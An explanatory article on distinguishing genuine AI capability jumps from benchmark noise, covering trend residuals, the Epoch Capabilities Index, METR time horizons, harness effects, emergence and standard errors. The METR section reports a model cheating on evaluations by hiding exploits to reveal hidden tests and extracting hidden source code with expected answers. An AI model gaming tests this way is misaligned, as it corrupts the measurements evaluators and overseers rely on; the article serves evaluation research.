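# Telling a real jump in AI capability from noise in evaluation scores

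## What counts as a capability jump

Developers and independent evaluators track the progress of AI systems with benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of marking them. When researchers plot the scores of successive AI models against their release dates on a suitable scale, the points often lie close to a straight line. A capability jump is an abrupt rise in what the systems can do, larger than would be expected from the earlier trend over the same period. It should show up as a point well above the line, but points also land there for other reasons.

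METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a human 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The estimate also put the model above the trend line on METR's chart. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little to establish an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, and Lee left open whether the apparent acceleration was real.

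### Four explanations for one high score

When a score is above the trend, the capability may have jumped, with progress then continuing at its old pace from a higher level. Progress may have become lastingly faster, which is a slope change and can happen with or without a jump. The score may be an outlier, raised by chance and not sustained in later scores. Or it may be an artefact of a change in the test, the scoring or the set-up, which shifted the scores while the capability stayed on its old course.

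An invented series shows how these come apart. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and the first four score 100, 104, 108 and 112 on some index. The line predicts 116 for the fifth model. It scores 122. The next three scores should then run roughly as follows:

| Explanation | Sixth model | Seventh model | Eighth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level, old pace afterwards | 126 | 130 | 134 |
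| Slope change, now 10 points per release | 132 | 142 | 152 |
| Outlier due to chance | 120 | 124 | 128 |
| Artefact, new set-up kept | 126 | 130 | 134 |
| Artefact, old set-up restored | 120 | 124 | 128 |

The scores expected after a jump and after a slope change move six points further apart with every release, so a few more releases will show which one happened. The scores expected after a jump and after an outlier stay six points apart, so if scores ordinarily vary by three or four points, one more score will not distinguish them, though several might.

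Waiting for more scores doesn't separate a jump from an artefact whose cause stays in place, because both produce the same row of scores. It helps to rerun an earlier model under the new set-up. If the fourth model scored 112 originally and scores 118 when rerun, the extra six points come from the set-up.

A real series can also combine these explanations. If the pace rose to 7 points per release and the fifth model also had 3 points of luck, the fifth score would again be 122, and the next three would be 126, 133 and 140. The sixth score would exactly match the prediction of a pure jump.

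### The score and the capability

A benchmark yields a score; the capability behind it is something evaluators infer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that most people who report AI test results skip over this step and leave their theory of capability unstated. The plainest such theory comes from the testing of humans:

observed score = true score + error

Here the error averages out to zero over repeated tests and has nothing to do with how able the test-taker is. That is tolerable for people. For AI systems it fails, Jo and Wilson argue, because their results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, with settings such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and with context such as the standing instructions that precede the question. So they add terms:

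observed score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + … + error

A jump or a slope change is a change in the true score. An artefact can come from a change in one of the shift terms, and a chance outlier comes from a large error. Repeating the test averages out the error but not the shifts, so a thousand more runs with the same flawed prompt only give a very precise estimate of the true score plus the shift.

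The trend line is the straight line that best fits the earlier scores against release date. The residual is the observed score minus the score the line predicts, here 122 − 116 = 6. The line should be fitted only to the earlier scores, because including a surprising score pulls the line toward it and shrinks its residual. If the fit includes the fifth score in the invented series, the least-squares line rises by 5.2 points per release instead of 4, predicts 119.6 for the fifth model and leaves a residual of only 2.4.

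Sampling error is the uncertainty in one model's score that comes from a limited number of questions and attempts. A model that would solve half of an endless supply of similar questions will usually solve between 40 and 60 of any 100. Scatter is the typical size of the residuals around the trend. It includes sampling error and real differences between models, such as when one developer spends unusually heavily on a training run or another rushes a release. Suppose the invented index has a sampling error of 1 point and a scatter of 3. The residual of 6 is then six times the sampling error but only twice the scatter. Someone who checks only the error bar on a single score will therefore announce jumps far too often.

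### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The invented index was conveniently straight. Raw benchmark scores are not, since they cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a single benchmark often goes from too hard to too easy within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

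score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped function. The model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score is near zero when capability is far below that point and near 100% when it is far above, and in between it rises almost linearly with capability.

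The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower its useful middle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow band, while questions of more varied difficulty cover a wider range but leave fewer at each level, which makes scores noisier.

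The curve also shows why a large gain in percentage score may not reflect a large gain in capability, and vice versa. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 54% requires 1.6 index points, while going from 95% to 99% requires 16.5. The same four-percentage-point gain therefore represents about ten times as much progress near the ceiling, where it depends on only a handful of questions.

Models that never took the same test can still share the scale if a chain of common benchmarks connects them. Suppose the slope is still 0.1 and model A scores 50% on a medium benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 10 points higher than A's. B then scores 50% on a hard benchmark that A never took. That benchmark must therefore be 10 points harder than the medium one, and we would expect A to score about 27% on it. Ho and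 colleagues solved for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power. This matters when looking for jumps, because the formula does not force the index to rise steadily over time. Ho and colleagues still found a roughly linear rise at the frontier.

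The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it now estimates the rest with a Bayesian model that gives each score a 90% interval (the 2025 paper used least squares). Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also says that all scores are refitted jointly, so an old model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive. A model's residual can therefore change slightly even if no one has retested that model.

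The larger simplification is reducing capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model specialised in this way can score higher or lower on the index depending on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

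### METR's time horizon

METR's measure gives up that breadth in exchange for a unit people can picture. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable times, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks.) The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

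ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes on the task. The 50% horizon, the t at which p is one half, is 2^(a/b). It measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours.

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, so a model's distance from the trend line is measured in doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons in the original plot doubled every four months. At that pace, the interval covers about fifteen months of progress. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated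 METR's measurements in November 2026, and Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect a larger or smaller jump in capability, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a more flexible model of how difficulty depends on the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, and get steadily harder beyond that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

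The choice of axis also matters in a simpler way. An increase in the time horizon from 6 hours to 12 is one doubling, which corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when Epoch AI launched the index. On a linear axis, the same increase looks like a sudden surge because it adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined. A claim that capability jumped therefore needs to specify the scale and the earlier trend on that scale.

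### What depends on the verdict

The two interpretations differ first in their forecasts. Treating the invented score of 122 as a jump gives a forecast of 134 three releases later, while treating it as a full slope change gives 152.

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute arose over whether Anthropic's models had begun improving faster or had made a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the company's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), granted that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thought the scores of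 Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out.

Safety commitments depend on what counts as a capability jump. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. An estimate of 1.9 years of progress in one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, leaves open whether the threshold has been reached. Outsiders also can't easily check the wider case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

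Telling a jump from noise also matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. A developer that mistakes an artefact for a jump holds the model back unnecessarily, while one that dismisses a real jump as noise may release the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. The developer usually has to decide before the next three scores are available.

### Bayes' rule

Choosing early means putting probabilities on the explanations with the data at hand. Bayes' rule says how, and its odds form is the handiest:

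posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are how many times more probable the first hypothesis is than the second before the new data come in. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Their product is the odds after the data come in.

Suppose it rains on one night in ten in a dry town, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 9. One morning the lawn is wet. The lawn is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of dew, after 15% of dry nights. The wet lawn therefore favours rain by a Bayes factor of 90 / 15 = 6, but the posterior odds are still only 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, so it probably didn't rain.

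High scores work the same way. Even if a score is far more probable under a jump than under the old trend, a jump can still be unlikely if jumps are rare enough. With four explanations instead of two, evaluators multiply the prior probability of each by the probability of the observed score under it, then divide each product by the sum of all four products. Evaluators can often confirm or rule out the artefact directly, unlike the other three explanations, because somebody knows whether the test, the scoring or the set-up changed.

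## First check: did the test change, or only the way it is scored?

To look for an artefact, the evaluator mostly reads the details of how the tests were run and reruns an older model. The evaluator first checks that both models faced the same questions with the same tools, then checks the harness, the inference budget and the scoring rule, in that order. The harness is the software that passes questions to a model and determines how much of its own earlier work the model can see. The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use to answer.

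Three subtler checks follow: whether the questions were in the model's training data, whether either score is near the bottom or top of the test's range, and whether an index such as the ECI combined different benchmarks for the two models.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day the model launched in September 2026.

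ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations. The foundation ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

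| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. On the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting moves the score by 45 points. Higher effort doesn't always cost more. The Standard run at "max" cost $26,098, while the one at "none" cost $49,791. An evaluator who wants to hold the budget constant therefore has to say whether "budget" means the effort setting, the number of tokens or the dollar cost.

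OpenAI had seen the same effect with Sol two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but both runs used the same model, so the 25-point gain can't be an improvement in the model.

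After Astra's launch, a widely shared comparison put its score at 99.9% and Sol's at 7.8%. TNW printed it too, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so 55 points of the gap remain when both models use it, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. The split could be different if both models were compared on the Provider Adapter, because a harness can help one model more than another. To separate the effects of model and harness, an evaluator would run both models on both harnesses with the same games.

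Even a rough calculation shows that the percentages alone don't establish a change of pace, although the like-for-like gap still looks enormous and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The natural way to compare scores on an S-curve is by their odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. The odds rose about twentyfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about twentyfold again from Sol to Astra. The second step looks far bigger in percentage points because it crosses the steep middle of the curve. The calculation is rough because the score measures efficiency rather than a share of questions answered, and because 0.43% is very close to the floor.

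TNW reports that Astra did no better than the model it replaced on another measure, the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own evaluations. Both models scored 61. If Astra's capability jumped, it jumped much more in some areas than in others.

Tools can matter as much as memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

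### Three time horizons for one model

Even under an unchanged scoring rule, scores can shift if a new model behaves differently from its predecessors. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On METR's usual agent harness, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

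The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last rows differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of both.

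The rows depend on different assumptions if we treat them as estimates of what Sol could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, while counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts assumes that they were no harder for Sol than the ones it made honestly. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The true value probably lies between the first and last rows, but that range is too wide to be much help.

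METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't count as new evidence that the trend held.

The standard rule also doesn't make Sol comparable with models that rarely cheated, because it lowers Sol's score more than theirs. Evaluators can report both models' scores under each way of counting cheating, or close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR believes the harness prompts and the exact task wording influence how often models cheat, so rewording an instruction could also shift the time horizon.

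### Contamination, floors, ceilings and changing indices

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This raises its score on those questions without a matching rise on new ones. Evaluators look for contamination by comparing the model's scores on public questions with its scores on questions the test's makers have kept private. A gap between the two scores proves little by itself. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the set used for official scores, but the second set may be harder.

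A better comparison is with an older model trained before the questions came out. Suppose it scores 40% on the public questions and 38% on the private ones, while the new model scores 70% and 50%. The older model's 2-point gap suggests that difficulty explains only a few points of the new model's 20-point gap. Contamination is then the first explanation to check for the rest, and the 50% is the safer score to compare with the trend.

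Scores near 0% or 100% can mislead even when the questions haven't leaked. In the Provider Adapter runs, Astra scored 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high". That is a fourteenfold difference in odds, nearly as large as the difference between Sol and Astra on the Standard harness, and it comes from lowering one setting. Near 0%, models can improve a great deal while still scoring zero, so the first score above zero looks like a sudden jump. When the surprising score comes from an index, evaluators can recompute the index without the benchmarks on which either model scored, say, below 5% or above 95%, and see how much of the residual remains.

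An index can also move because the benchmarks in it changed. Suppose a model scores 156 on coding benchmarks and 144 on visual ones, and the index is a plain average. With three benchmarks of each kind, the model's index score is 150. Adding three more coding benchmarks raises it to 152, though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator can rule this out by recomputing both models' index scores from only the benchmarks they have in common. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index with harder tasks the day after it scored Astra, according to TNW, so scores from before and after the rebuild can't be compared directly. Anthropic's AECI can shift for the same reason.

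### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Suppose that neither the questions nor the set-up changed, and that the score still shot up. The metric itself may have turned smooth progress into an apparent jump. This happens easily when a task has many steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are equally reliable and independent of each other, the chance of success on ten steps is

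success = p¹⁰

where p is the reliability of one step. Take four successive models, each with half the error rate of the one before:

| Reliability per step | Average steps per error | Success on ten steps | Success on twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% | 36% |

The error rate halved with every release, but in the ten-step scores alone, the skill seems to be missing from the first model and to appear suddenly over the next three. On the twenty-step task, the same jump comes about one release later, so the date of the apparent jump depends on the length of the task.

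If a task has ten independent steps, the tenth root of the success rate gives the reliability per step. On real tasks, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than this formula predicts. The formula also fails when some steps are much harder than others.

The rise in the ten-step score is also real. A customer who needs the whole task done gets very little from the second model and a good deal from the fourth. But the rise doesn't show that something abrupt happened inside the model, and it isn't a reason to expect another 25 points from the next release. If the error rate halves once more, the ten-step score rises by 18 points.

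### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which language models seemed to gain a skill suddenly as developers trained bigger ones. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Its charts show performance against training computation rather than release date, but the same question applies of whether the jumps are real.

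On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump only at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the big redesign they had suggested.

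Wei and colleagues already recognized that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. They checked six of the tasks with cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure that falls as a model gives the right answer more probability, and found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. They didn't think scoring fully explained the jumps, because abrupt rises also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

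A year later came a much more sweeping claim. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden rises came mainly from the researchers' choice of metric. Their model is the ten-step calculation with tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) in place of steps:

accuracy ≈ (probability that one token is correct)^L

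Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. If the probability of getting a single token right improves smoothly with model size, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. The researchers also generated more test questions, which showed that the smaller models' accuracy had always been above zero. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so a test of 100 questions will most likely record no correct answers.

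They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That share is weaker evidence if a large part of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. Rescoring the same answers with a different metric is better evidence because nothing else changes.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and some later results support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks throughout training and plotted their results against the training loss. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. The same was true of two continuous measures, the probability of the correct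 choice and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. A continuous metric therefore removes some jumps but not others, so evaluators have to try it case by case.

Some abrupt changes also have a known mechanism. Induction heads are small circuits inside a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text, they make "B" more likely when "A" comes up again. Researchers at Anthropic found that these circuits form within a short stretch of training, and that the loss shows a visible bump at the same time. The bump is small because the loss averages over everything the model predicts, but tasks that depend on copying a pattern improve a great deal. So a smooth overall curve doesn't prove that every skill improved smoothly. *Evidence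 of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports another case, in which several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

### The luck of a training run

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. They trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters. Some had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, and others had largely failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

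Chance variation between training runs can produce a jump in any series with only one model per size. Suppose the chance that a run acquires the skill is 20% at the first size, 50% at the second and 80% at the third. The average over many runs climbs steadily. But a developer who trains one model at each size is equally likely to see failure, failure, success or failure, success, success. Both show an abrupt jump, and its position depends on luck. There is also an 8% chance of seeing success, failure, success.

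The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the metric alone hadn't created them. They found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. They reset part of a half-billion-parameter language model in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others didn't. A model three times as large learned the format consistently under the same treatment.

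This makes it harder for someone judging a release to tell a jump from an outlier. A model from a lucky training run really does have the skill, so its high score isn't a measurement error. But the next model may lack the skill, and then the high score will look like an outlier in the series. How far this applies to frontier models is uncertain, since nobody trains one 80 times. The clusters appeared in single skills, while the general training loss varied smoothly from run to run, so this kind of luck should affect a broad index less than a single benchmark.

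### If capability has no natural scale

Switching to a smoother metric helps only if it measures the capability more closely, and it is hard to say what would make a metric do that. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves abruptly under a pass-or-fail metric but continuously under a finer one.

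Progress across the last three models in the ten-step table can be correctly described in three different ways. Reliability per step went up by 10 points and then by 5, which looks like a slowdown. Success on ten steps went up by 24 points and then by 25, which looks steady. The average number of steps per error went up by 5 and then by 10, which looks like acceleration.

The ECI has the same problem. Its units are equal only because Epoch AI assumes an S-curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Relabelling the axis can turn any rising series of scores into a straight line. For example, in the invented series 100, 104, 108, 112, 122, relabelling the last value as 116 removes the jump.

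But relabelling the scores never changes their order, so a model that beat all its predecessors still beats them. It doesn't change the dates either. If one developer took three months to go from 112 to 122 and its rivals each took nine, those times stay the same on any scale.

The new labels must also apply to every model. If a rival's scores had risen evenly through the same range, from 112 to 115, 118 and 121, squeezing that range would make its progress seem to slow there for no reason. This check only works when there are other models in the same range. If a frontier model has just set a record, the comparison has to wait until others catch up.

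If scores on a scale chosen in advance have followed a straight line for two years and the next score is far above it, the jump is a surprise whatever the units mean, because a forecast that used to work has failed. The jump is much weaker evidence if someone chose the scale after seeing the score. Evaluators can guard against this by naming the scale before they run the test and reporting the result on at least one other scale.

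The objection also doesn't weaken the comparison of harnesses. When the same model scores 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, the difference isn't an improvement in the model, whichever axis is used. If an evaluator can't obtain the old set-up or rerun the old model, the change in score could still be an artefact, and the evaluator needs to assign that possibility its own prior probability.

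## How large is the noise? Questions, attempts and differences between models

Even if the evaluator finds no artefact, and the questions, harness and scoring rule were the same for every model, the new score could still be high by chance. How much the score can vary by chance depends first on the number of questions.

### The standard error of one score

Take a model that answers each question correctly with probability p, and score every answer 1 or 0. The average score is then p. A correct answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

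p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add up to n·p(1 − p) for n questions. The benchmark score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the value it would settle at with endless questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 43 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 43) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 35% to 65%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 172.

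*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a huge imaginary pool of similar ones, so that the error bar describes the underlying skill. Benchmark writers don't really choose questions at random, and the formula can't account for any bias their choices introduce. The error bar is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, and few people report even that. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics.

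### Very small tests and perfect scores

The factor of 1.96 assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption, which is a good approximation with thousands of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

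The formula fails most obviously when a model solves every task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has only six tasks in its main cybersecurity suite that it estimates would take experts eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. With p = 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though six tasks can't establish that the model never fails.

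A Bayesian interval avoids this. If every true success rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable beforehand (a uniform prior), the probabilities after the test follow a Beta distribution:

true rate ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

Six successes and no failures give Beta(7, 1), whose 95% interval runs from 59% to 99.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or the Wilson interval, which needs no prior. For a score near 50% on 43 questions, the two intervals differ by less than a percentage point at each end.

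Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Arawjo reached the same conclusion from separate simulations and wrote software that doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 questions. Miller's simple formula is fine for large benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that. But the tests that matter most for the newest models tend to be small, because hard questions are expensive to write and check.

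Knowing more about the questions can make a small test more informative. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, picked questions that separated strong models from weak ones and measured how often six OpenAI models solved each. They then used those rates to place other models in the ranking. With 20 questions, the method still put at least 65% probability on a single position for every model tested. With ten or fewer, the probability of DeepSeek-R1's most likely position fell below 50%.

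*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a hierarchical model for benchmarks made up of several tasks. The model estimates scores for all the tasks together, which makes the scores for tasks with few questions less noisy.

### What repeated attempts can and can't do

Language models give different answers when asked the same question again, so evaluators often run each question several times and average. This removes only part of the noise. If each question gets K attempts, Miller's variance formula is

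variance of the score = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

V_questions measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and V_answers measures how much its answers vary on the same question. Extra attempts at each question reduce only the noise from V_answers.

Miller works through a case in which the success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. V_questions is then 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6, which add up to the familiar 1/4. On a test of 43 questions, those values give:

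| Attempts per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 6.2 points |
| 4 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 4.4 points |

If an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 43 questions, using n = 430 in the simple formula gives 2.4 points. This is half the correct value, because ten answers to one question provide little information about the other questions in the pool.

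In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to measure the noise from variation in a model's answers. The score of the same model in the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Every run used the same questions, so this spread doesn't include noise from the choice of questions.

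Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't eliminate the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller advises against it because it can increase V_questions. For example, a model might take a true-or-false test on which its success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At zero temperature it always gives its more probable answer, so a 60% success rate becomes 100% and a 40% rate becomes 0%. V_answers disappears, but V_questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts per question can't reduce it.

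The shortage of questions also limits more elaborate methods. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per question to estimate how a model would perform over 60 attempts. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling more answers until the Bayesian intervals are narrow enough, and declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals don't overlap. This rule is strict because, for two independent scores with equal standard errors, 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is 2.8 times its own standard error, rather than the usual 1.96.

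### Related questions

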